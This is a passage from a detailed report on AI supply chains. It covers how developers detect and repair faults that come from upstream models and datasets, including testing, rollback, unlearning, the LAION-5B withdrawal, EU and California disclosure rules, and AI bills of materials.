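Storing the old version's summaries lets the developer compare both versions on the same notes, so it needs fewer of them. If the update introduces errors into 4% of summaries and corrects 1%, about 430 notes are enough to detect the difference. But stored summaries don't help with new questions. To find out later how the old version handled children's doses, the developer needs the old model, which it can keep only if it has the weights.

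A simpler measure doesn't require anyone to judge the answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two consecutive versions of a system respond to the same request in different ways:

D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)]

Here x is a request and g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 test requests get a different kind of outcome after an update, D is 3%, and someone can review those 30. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes in an answer's content. For example, D would be zero if the only change were that a summary now left out a drug dose, because the system would still be producing a summary.

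Faults confined to a few cases take far more data to find. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87% only on notes about young children, which make up 2% of traffic. If the developer knows which notes are affected, it has to collect about 88,500 notes to get 1,770 about young children. If it does not know, it can look only at overall accuracy, which falls from 90% to 89.94%. Detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million checked summaries for each version. The developer could avoid almost all of that work if the base model's maker mentioned the problem with children's notes.

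Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer who tests daily can expect about 18 a year. Lowering that risk to 0.1% raises the number of cases needed for each version from 1,770 to about 3,850.

Checking only whether a hosted model has changed is much cheaper than a full test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs. The text-only method costs about $0.52 a year per endpoint, at the average price of the endpoints in its trial. Neither method shows whether the product has got better or worse, but a developer could use either to decide when to pay for a full test.

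### Is testing the finished product enough?

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, calls continuous regression testing (repeating the same tests to catch anything that has got worse) the "only reliable defence against drift". A reader might conclude from this that a developer who tests its product well does not need to know what the product was built from.

A wrong summary harms patients whatever its origin, and a test can catch an error that no supplier knew about. Even with a complete list of upstream components, the developer would not know whether the summaries were accurate. Large faults are also easy to find without such a list. If a supplier replaced the official Gemini model with one that scored 37% instead of 84% on medical questions, the developer would detect the drop with a few dozen questions.

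The argument works best when a developer can test an update before customers receive it. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block updates failing set standards. A developer who runs downloaded weights can run these checks on every update before releasing it. If a hosted model changes without notice, the developer can run them only after the new version is in use.

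Even if the tests eventually detect a change, the delay lets more faulty summaries through. Suppose the summariser writes 1,000 summaries a day and clinicians check 50 of them. If the share without faults fell from 90% to 87%, clinicians would need about 35 days to check the 1,770 summaries required to detect the fall. The tool would produce about 1,060 more faulty summaries than before in that time. A notice sent before the update could have prevented them.

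Testing also works less well when the fault is rare, as with the drug name, or when the test cases were in an ancestor's training data. It can find only the kinds of error its designers thought to measure. Anthropic knew which models it was running and had its own evaluations, but still missed a problem its users had noticed. Knowing the models' ancestry would not have been enough to catch it either, but tracing the fault required access to the servers and their history.

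If the summariser's developer can either test the product or identify its upstream components, but not both, it should test the product, because a list of components cannot show that a summary is wrong. But asking a supplier to name its base model and host takes very little effort, and the developer then knows which changelogs and status pages to read and which rare cases to add to its tests.

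## Which repairs are lost when upstream components are unknown or out of reach?

To fix a fault, a developer needs control as well as knowledge. If the note summariser's developer learned which 300 of its 1,000 test cases were in the base model's training data, it could drop them from the test the same day, because it had lacked only that information. But if the summariser ran on a hosted model and the host withdrew the version that worked best, the developer might have no way to get that version back, even if it knew everything about it.

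Disclosure would solve the developer's problem with the test cases, but not its problem with the withdrawn model.

### Changes that a developer can't undo

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues define this lack of control formally. They assume that each component has a different owner, which controls only the operation h that produces it. There is "m-dispersed control" at a component v if the owners of its ancestors within m hops could change their operations such that no new choice of h<sub>v</sub> would make v behave as it did before.

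Some upstream changes are easy to reverse. Suppose one company's speech model transcribes doctors' visits and another company's model reads the transcripts. If an update makes the speech model write "BP" instead of "blood pressure", the second company can add a line of code that changes it back. But suppose the update makes the speech model write "hydroxyzine", an allergy drug, even when the doctor says "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. Let x and y be two recordings that differ only in which drug the doctor names, a the speech model and v the model that reads its transcripts. Then

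h′<sub>a</sub>(x) = h′<sub>a</sub>(y), so h′<sub>v</sub>(h′<sub>a</sub>(x)) = h′<sub>v</sub>(h′<sub>a</sub>(y))

whatever h′<sub>v</sub> the second company chooses. Its model has to treat the two patients alike, even if it could tell them apart before. Hopkins and colleagues note that a company in this position may have to change suppliers to meet its own design goals.

Almost every supply chain meets this definition, because it requires only one possible irreversible change, and a supplier could always replace its model with one that returns blank pages. Whether a chain meets it also depends on the developer's resources. A company with enough data and computing power could fine-tune a base model until little of its original behaviour remained, but a small company could not. The definition is therefore a poor guide to how serious the problem is for a particular developer, which depends on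 the changes its suppliers actually make and the repairs it can still carry out.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | What the developer must know | What it must control | Where it usually fails | What disclosure would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Which component changed, and its last good version | A saved copy, or a host that still runs the old version | At the nearest hosted model, even one hop up | Which version to ask for |
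| Patch | What the fault is and whether its own model has it | Its own model's weights, or the software around them | One hop: a fix to the parent does not change the developer's own copy | News of the fault and the fix |
| Retrain from a clean ancestor | The last ancestor without the fault, and every later step | That ancestor's weights, the later training data and enough computing power | At the first step with private weights or data, often two hops up | Where to restart |
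| Remove the influence of bad data | Which data, and which components learned from it | The weights, and usually a copy of the data | One hop: the developer's fine-tuning can undo its supplier's removal | What to test for |
| Recall | Who has copies | The copies, or some power over the people who hold them | At the first copy that someone downloads | Whom to contact |
| Replace a component | Which component is at fault, and the substitute's ancestors | The choice of supplier | Two hops: the developer can't choose its supplier's suppliers | Whether the substitute has the same fault |

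A cooperative supplier can extend any of these distances by making the repair itself.

### Returning to an earlier version

The quickest repair is often to go back to the version that worked. A developer who runs downloaded weights needs only a saved copy, which takes up about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Going back also restores any faults the update had fixed.

With a hosted model, the host decides how long the old version remains available. Adobe lets customers use other companies' models inside its products, and the July 2026 version of its *Generative AI model retirement* lists the ones it is withdrawing. Google's image models Imagen 3 and 4 and its video models Veo 2 and 3 had a retirement date of 11 June 2026. OpenAI's video model Sora 2 and two models from the video company Runway followed on 23 July. A later version of the list adds four Gemini 2.5 models and a preview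 of Gemini 3 Flash, with a retirement date of 10 September, and OpenAI's image model, with a date of 23 October.

Adobe says it withdraws models for reasons including low usage, quality concerns, expired contracts and the end of the maker's support. So Adobe may withdraw a model that its maker still sells elsewhere, and a customer who follows only the maker's announcements could miss the withdrawal date.

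The length of notice determines whether a customer can test a replacement in time. If a full test of the summariser takes 150 hours of clinicians' time, the three months' notice that OpenAI and Mistral gave in Facchini's study is more than enough. With Together AI's minimum of two weeks, the test would occupy about two clinicians full-time and leave no time to correct any problems they found.

A developer whose supplier uses the hosted model has even less control. It can ask the supplier to go back to the old version, but the supplier may have other customers who prefer the new one.

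### Why a fix to a base model stops there

A programmer can usually replace a faulty software library with a corrected version and rebuild the app. Replacing the base model doesn't repair a fine-tuned model in the same way, because fine-tuning alters a copy of the base model's weights. If b is the base model's weights and Δ is the changes the summariser's developer made by fine-tuning, the summariser is b + Δ. When the base model's maker corrects a fault with a change δ and releases b + δ, the file on the developer's server is still b + Δ. The summariser keeps the fault until somebody produces b + δ + Δ or something equivalent.

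Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for descendants of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged with security warnings, for example because a model's file could run hidden code when someone opened it. They found 419 descendants, which came from 136 of the flagged models. The database had also flagged 43 of these descendants. The true number of descendants is probably higher, because most models on the site don't name a parent.

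One flagged model, a small classifier that judges the mood of a text, had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four had moved to SafeTensors, a file format that can't carry code, while the others kept the older format. That doesn't by itself make them dangerous, and Nguyen and colleagues say only that the vulnerability may have spread, since the database had not scanned most of them. But the publishers of these models had named the parent, and they could have converted their files without retraining or permission from upstream. Most had not, so developers may leave a repair undone even when they know the upstream component and can make the repair themselves.

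### Moving a fine-tune to a new base

The summariser's developer still has the hospital's notes, so it can fine-tune the corrected base model on them. For a company with many products, this takes a lot of processor time. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that a provider with 2,000 customised versions of one base model, each taking four hours to retrain, would need about 8,000 hours of processor time for every update to the base.

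Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the simplest alternative, adding b, δ and Δ together. They took the changes that Meta's fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.0 and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.6% to 79.8% without further training. Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%.

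To find out when this works, Lin and colleagues treated five saved versions of OLMo 2, from different points in its training, as if they were successive releases. They fine-tuned each version on the same mathematics examples, then added the resulting changes to other versions. The table shows the results for the last version.

| What the researchers did to version 5 | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
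| Nothing | 65.5% |
| Added the changes from fine-tuning version 1 | 19.6% |
| Added the changes from fine-tuning version 2 | 17.3% |
| Added the changes from fine-tuning version 3 | 70.3% |
| Added the changes from fine-tuning version 4 | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuned version 5 directly | 75.5% |

Adding changes from a recent version worked as well as fresh fine-tuning, but adding changes from an old one ruined the model. A developer could therefore reasonably try adding its earlier changes after a small correction to the base model, but should test the result before using it. A developer who has skipped several releases will probably have to retrain.

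Xu and colleagues found that the proportions matter too. They worked with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model to fine-tune it with less compute. Combining an old adapter with the base model's own changes at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy on a task of sorting news posts. Scaling the adapter up and the base's changes down raised accuracy to 77.2%. Their full method then trains the adapter further, and was up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested. It needs the weights of both the old and new base models, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

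*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters that learn one person's habits on a phone, such as how that person tags films. When the base model's maker changed only the model's weights, the old adapter still loaded, but it lost 7.2 points of accuracy and changed 23% of the answers it used to get right. Across generations, such as from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the adapter did not fit at all because the new model had different layers and a different vocabulary.

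One solution is to use the old personalised model as a teacher. The phone records the old model's answers to stored film descriptions, then trains a new adapter to give the same answers. This kept accuracy at its earlier level and within 1.7 points of the accuracy from retraining on the user's own tags. For one 4-billion-parameter upgrade, the process took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the phone's battery.

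This method could be a poor choice if the old base is being replaced because it has a fault. The old model would be the teacher, so the new adapter could learn the fault along with the user's habits. Chen and colleagues did not test this. The risk is probably small when the teacher supplies only a choice among 15 film tags, and larger when it writes whole summaries. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes another way to move a fine-tune without retraining, urges developers to keep checking the updated models for errors and biases.

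A developer can also patch the fine-tuned model directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a training-free safety patch for organisations that use other people's fine-tuned models without knowing fully how the suppliers made them. To apply such a patch, a developer needs access to the weights and can know little about the model's history, but still has to know what kind of behaviour to correct.

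### Starting again from a clean ancestor

If nobody can correct a faulty model, a developer can go back to an ancestor that predates the fault and repeat the later steps. The summariser's developer may have only one step to repeat, but repairing a longer chain this way requires material from several companies.

Suppose NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B inherited a fault from Alibaba's training of Qwen2.5-Math. NVIDIA could download Qwen2.5, the last model in the chain without the fault. But before repeating its own training, the only step it controls, it would need a corrected version of Alibaba's trillion tokens of mathematical text and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. It could skip Alibaba's and DeepSeek's steps and train Qwen2.5 directly, but the result would be a different model, possibly a worse one.

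A developer who doesn't know where a fault began may restart training too late and keep the fault, or restart too early and repeat work unnecessarily. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of Olmo 3, so an outsider with enough computing power could find the right stage and restart from it.

### Does unlearning last?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that was never trained on the data. If it worked reliably, the base model's maker could delete a patient's records from the model and every later customer would benefit.

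Further training often restores knowledge that a model was made to unlearn. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two leading methods to make a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology. When they then fine-tuned it on school mathematics or news articles, it gradually regained its ability to answer questions about hazardous biology. The method that initially removed more knowledge lost its effect faster.

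*Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to shallow unlearning, in which some of the model's units learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge but the knowledge remains. Later training can weaken the suppression.

Whether a model relearns deleted information seems to depend more on the form of the new training data than on its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had a model unlearn what it knew about ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. Questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, did little to bring back their names. Questions that asked for other authors' names, in the same form as the deleted questions, brought them back much more readily, in one case after only a few training steps.

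If the base model's maker had removed some patients' notes, the summariser's developer could revive them by fine-tuning, because it trains on other notes with the same layout, which are the data most likely to bring them back. The developer wouldn't know to check for this unless the maker had said what it removed, and the maker can't publish the deleted records without exposing the patients again. The maker could instead offer to test customers' fine-tuned models itself.

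Better methods may change this. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning it. Wang and colleagues trained the model to resist fine-tuning during unlearning, which improved its robustness by an average of 23% over one of the leading methods across six kinds of later training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a method whose deletions did not resurface after harmless further training. Yet *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), published three months later, still summarises the evidence as showing that unlearned models recover the deleted material once training resumes. It also argues for a stricter test, which compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data but received the same fine-tuning. Testers need that comparison to distinguish recovered knowledge from a good guess.

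To do its own unlearning, a developer usually needs a copy of the unwanted data, but the summariser's developer has never had the web corpus.

### LAION-5B

The most important case of a withdrawn dataset is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION published it for research. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found them mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those in child-protection databases. Outside organisations then verified further suspected images.

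The developers of the Stable Diffusion image generators had trained them on parts of the dataset. Google had confirmed using LAION data for the first version of Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images were probably influencing what such tools could produce, although they were a tiny fraction of the dataset.

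LAION took the dataset down at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before publication. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links that matched the child-protection organisations' lists, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found, and that many of the 2,236 were probably dead.

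LAION also let people repair older copies by comparing them with the new version, Re-LAION-5B, and deleting every link missing from the new one. A list of only the illegal links would have told people where to find the images. One version of Re-LAION-5B made those links harder to pick out by also omitting about 65 million others, so only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links was a suspected match. The owner of a dataset made from LAION-5B could repair it this way, however many hops away it was, if they heard about the problem and the dataset still contained the links.

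Nobody can do the same with a trained model, because its weights contain no list of links to compare. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway had created the model with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it the same week LAION released the cleaned dataset. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained.

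The model remained available after the removal because a community account on Hugging Face kept offering a copy, last updated in September 2024, with a download count of 2.36 million. Removing the original mostly broke other people's software. A month later, CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, pointed out that the instructions for a ByteDance model still sent users to the missing page. Another user, aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the error for a licensing problem and asked for access. A reply recommended the community copy, saying it had "the same content".

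These developers knew which base model they were using, and anyone could read about its training data, but they lacked a clean version of the model and the means to train one. Developers with their own copies could keep their products running after Runway withdrew the model, but those copies made a recall impossible. Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are similarly hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the data.

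### Replacing a supplier

A developer who can't repair a component may be able to replace it, but this can fail, as in a hypothetical sepsis case from Hopkins and colleagues. An update makes a speech-to-text model mistranscribe some medical terms, and another company's sepsis model gets worse because it uses the transcripts in patients' records.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to such a harm:

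- Recourse stops the harm. For example, a hospital turns the sepsis model off.
- Repair corrects it, ideally returning everyone to where they were before.
- Reparation compensates the people or organisations that suffered it.
- Prevention avoids the harm before it happens.

Each response must be achievable, meaning technically, physically and legally possible, and have consensus, meaning that everyone whose help it needs either agrees or has to comply. The table applies these two conditions to a hospital in three kinds of market.

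| Response | Vertical integration: one firm sells the records system and both models | Horizontal integration: one firm sells both models, and another sells the records system | Free market: a different company sells each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop using the sepsis model, perhaps while still paying for it, or move to a rival's whole system at high cost | Stop using the sepsis model, which may mean giving up the speech model too | Switch to another sepsis model |
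| Repair | The firm can find the fault by comparing versions, but sets its own priorities | The firm can find the fault by comparing versions, but may not act until a regulator or many customers press it | Possible if the sepsis model's maker can adapt it to the new transcripts |
| Reparation | The hospital can compare the firm with its rivals in court, but can see little of what went wrong | The hospital can sue, but has little power to negotiate discounts or good contract terms | Discounts or refunds are likely, but a lawsuit needs evidence of where the fault began |
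| Prevention | Rely less on the sepsis model | Rely less on the sepsis model | Rely less on the sepsis model |

In the integrated markets, where one firm controls the models, most of these responses are achievable, but getting agreement on them is harder. The firm already has the information, and the hospital needs a way to make it act. In a free market, the hospital has more bargaining power because each supplier could lose the hospital's business, but the companies may be unable to find or correct the fault. Disclosure would therefore help the hospital most in the free market.

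Hopkins and colleagues built this case from published research, not from interviews or real failures. They seem too optimistic in judging that the sepsis model's maker could stop its own losses, even in a free market, by reverting to an earlier version of its model. The sepsis model has not changed, and an earlier version would receive the same faulty transcripts, so reverting would help only if that version relied less on dictated notes.

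For the same reason, Hopkins and colleagues warn that switching to another sepsis supplier may not help if the new model depends on the same speech model. Suppose the old sepsis model missed 10 of every 100 cases before the speech update and 16 after it. The hospital switches to a better model, which would miss 8 with correct transcripts but misses 14 with the faulty ones. The hospital sees missed cases fall from 16 to 14 and may conclude that it has solved the problem, although the faulty transcripts still cause 6 missed cases in every 100.

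Before switching, the hospital could compare patients whose doctors type their notes with similar patients whose doctors dictate them. If the sepsis model had got worse only for dictated notes, the hospital would have good reason to suspect the speech model. In the free-market version of the case, the hospital has its own contract with the speech company, so it can ask for the old version back or threaten to leave. The sepsis model's maker is losing customers and has a strong reason to investigate, but it has no contract with the speech company and can only ask the hospital to act.

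## Would disclosure laws and bills of materials let developers see further up the chain?

Lawmakers can require suppliers to disclose what went into their components, and suppliers can record it in a standard bill of materials. How much either would help the note summariser's developer depends on how many steps up the chain it covers, whether anyone can check it, and whether it shows links between upstream components, such as the overlap between the web corpus and the hospital dataset.

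| Law or proposal | How far it reaches | Links between ancestors | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documents for companies that build on a general-purpose model | One hop, plus an outline of that model's data | No | The EU's AI Office |
| EU public summary of training data | The model's main data sources, and its parents if it is a modified model | Only if two summaries name the same source | The AI Office; the public can read the summary but not the data |
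| EU supplier agreements for high-risk systems | One hop, or more if suppliers pass the duty on by contract | Only if someone asks | The parties and national authorities |
| EU product liability | Any component maker, but only after harm | Possibly, if the evidence includes them | A court |
| California's training-data law | Each developer's own training data | No | The public can read the summary but not the data |
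| AI bill of materials | As many hops as suppliers record | Only if somebody records them | Anyone who has the files, in part |

### What a base model's maker must disclose in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Some cover makers of "general-purpose" models, such as GPT or Qwen, which can do many kinds of tasks. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness. Makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

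The maker must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires enough detail for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's licence, architecture and number of parameters, and the "type and provenance" of the data used to train and test it.

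The list has no entry for a parent model or a teacher. Cursor could have given a customer every item on it without naming Kimi K2.5, although the architecture and parameter count would have given an expert a strong hint. The entry on data is also vague, so the summariser's developer might receive the name of the web corpus or only a phrase such as "publicly available web pages".

Makers don't have to supply this documentation for a model they release under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for Olmo 3, whose maker publishes everything, but open weights often come without information about the training data.

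Makers of open-source models must still publish a summary of their training content. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes the template as a list of the main data collections with an explanation of other sources. For text collected from the web, the maker lists the top tenth of sites by amount of content taken, and smaller companies can list fewer. A site with a few hundred specimen notes would probably not appear.

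The template also has a place for the maker of a modified model to name the general-purpose models it started from and link to their summaries. A developer could follow those links back through each earlier model, as long as every company along the way had to publish a summary.

### When a company that modifies a model must document it

Many companies that modify a general-purpose model don't have to document it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company takes on a maker's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, it has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

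A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold, which for most models is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Suppose the summariser's developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations,

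which is about 40,000 times below the threshold.

Cursor's own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the base model's training, so it would easily exceed the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to publish a summary with a link to Kimi K2.5, but a model built specifically for coding might not count.

The rule works less well for the chain behind NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. DeepSeek's fine-tuning on 800,000 examples and NVIDIA's later training each probably used far less than a third of the computing power used to train Alibaba's original model. Neither company would then have to publish a summary for its model, so a developer would depend on whatever papers the companies chose to write. If five companies in turn each added a quarter of the original's computing power, together they would have used more than its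 maker did, but none would have to document anything.

### Supplier agreements for high-risk systems

The Act requires written agreements with suppliers only for "high-risk" systems. These include tools that screen job applicants, so the maker of the hiring tool would need an agreement with each of the three firms whose models run before its own. The note summariser would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

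Under the current rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a supplier's agreement with the system's maker must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. A 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the publisher of an open dataset would not have to sign such an agreement.

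The article doesn't settle how far up the chain these agreements go. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two readings. Under one, the high-risk system's maker deals separately with every supplier in the chain. Under the other, it deals only with its direct suppliers, which collect what it needs from their own suppliers.

Suppose the hiring tool's three suppliers each have three suppliers, and each of those has three more. The first reading would require 39 agreements, many with companies whose names the maker doesn't know, while the second would require three. Schnurr prefers the second because nobody can sign a contract with a company they can't identify. But he acknowledges that Article 25(4) is "largely silent" about agreements between suppliers further up, which would depend on each supplier's own contracts.

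He also recommends that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This would protect a company that never knew where its model would end up, but it would limit the legal duty to one step up the chain. The think tank CERRE published the paper as part of a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may have to answer such requests. The practical argument is still sound, because if an AI agent calls a search engine while it is working, the search company may not know that it has become a supplier to a high-risk system.

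Where an agreement does apply, it could cover much of the information developers now lack. Schnurr's suggestions include results of bias checks, records of what a dataset contains, events that could make a component perform worse, and incidents in other products that use the same component. Reports of such incidents could alert the hiring tool's maker to a fault in its text extractor before an applicant learned of it.

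These rules have not taken effect yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

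Systems already on sale by those dates can stay exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need the agreements. The text doesn't cover cases where the maker keeps the tool's design the same but a supplier replaces a model inside it.

### The first enforcement requests

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

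The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 makers received them. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

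*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a post on a small Spanish technology blog, adds that the copyright requests especially targeted makers that had not published a training-data summary. The post is weak evidence on its own, but it fits an earlier complaint from an AI Office official. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted the official as saying that larger makers were hesitant to share information, including through the summary.

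The answers go to the AI Office, which has to keep trade secrets confidential, so a downstream developer learns nothing from them directly. The developer benefits if a request leads a maker to publish a missing summary or improve its documents. The developer can also complain to the office if a maker withholds documentation that the Act requires. Fines may be rare, since the European Commission describes talks with makers as its "first tool of choice".

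The AI Office's powers over finished products are narrower. Under the 2026 amendments, it supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. National authorities supervise most others. If the hiring tool went wrong, a national authority would probably investigate it, while the AI Office held the documents on any general-purpose model inside it.

### Liability after harm

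The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If the summariser leaves out a drug dose and a patient is injured, the patient can claim compensation from the summariser's developer without proving negligence. The patient can also claim from the maker of a component, such as the base model, if a defect in that component made the summariser defective.

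The patient first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

This could reach further up the chain than the AI Act's supplier agreements, because any maker of a defective component might have to produce its records. A court with records from both the base model's maker and the hospital might discover that the records overlap. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence that the company has, and only after somebody has been hurt.

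The directive may do more by giving developers an incentive to ask about a base model before they build on it, since they could be liable for its faults. The incentive is weaker for some suppliers. A maker that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity isn't liable under the directive, although a company that builds the software into a commercial product is. It's less clear how the directive applies to datasets, because it doesn't treat mere information as a product.

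### California's law and US procurement rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It covers anyone who materially changes a system by fine-tuning it and sets no threshold for computing power, so it applies to many companies that the EU's rules leave out.

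But each developer describes only the data it used itself and doesn't have to name a parent model. The law also doesn't cover the hospital if it only sells a dataset. And it excludes systems made for a hospital's medical staff, so the summariser's developer might not have to publish anything if it sold only to hospitals.

US government buyers have been more concerned with where components come from. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points to a law requiring federal contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the US government, drafted a contract clause on the origin of AI components.

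A rule like this must define origin. NVIDIA is an American company, but more than half of the Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues examined were built from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models. A rule based on the publisher's nationality would allow all of the Nemotron models, while one based on weights would exclude those built from Qwen. A rule that also covered training data might exclude others that were trained on text generated by a Qwen model.

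Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence a buyer requires should depend on the risk it wants to avoid. They don't recommend a particular restriction.

A contractor can honestly certify only what it can find out, and when Cursor released Composer 2, it hadn't told its customers about Kimi K2.5.

### What a bill of materials records

Software companies already use bills of materials to list the code libraries in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a library, companies can search their lists to see which programs contain it. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable list that also covers models and datasets.

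The two most common formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. Both can record a component's name, version, supplier and licence, as well as its own components. In SPDX, each link in the supply chain is a separate statement, such as that a model was "trainedOn" a certain dataset. CycloneDX can list a model's ancestors in a "pedigree" section and mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown.

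Here is a short AIBOM for the summariser, laid out as a table instead of computer code. The details are invented.

| Field | Summariser | Base model | Hospital dataset | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2 | 2.1 | March 2026 | Autumn 2025 |
| Obtained from | Own work | Its maker's website | The hospital | Not obtained |
| Made from | Base model, hospital dataset | Web corpus | The hospital's own notes | Public web pages |
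| Licence | Commercial | Open | No resale | Unknown |
| Checksum | a41c… | 7f09… | c2d8… | Unavailable |
| Known gaps | None | Any teacher models | None | Which sites it includes |

The checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code, so the developer can use the checksum to confirm that it has version 2.1 of the base model and not an altered copy.

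With this AIBOM, the developer could find out in seconds that its product was affected if someone reported a backdoor in version 2.1. It could also see that the question about teacher models is unanswered and ask the base model's maker.

### The overlap that the list leaves out

The list includes both the web corpus and the hospital dataset, but it doesn't show that the dataset contains part of the corpus. The hospital described the dataset as its own notes and didn't mention the specimen notes it had copied from the corpus. The developer's test therefore still overstates the summariser's accuracy.

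Both formats could record the missing arrow, but only if the hospital knew about it and entered it. Comparing the two datasets' checksums wouldn't reveal it, because different files have unrelated checksums even if they have 300 notes in common.

To find the overlap, someone has to compare the contents. The developer could do this with the base model's maker as follows:

1. The developer splits each of its 1,000 test notes into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words. A note of 200 words has 188 such runs.
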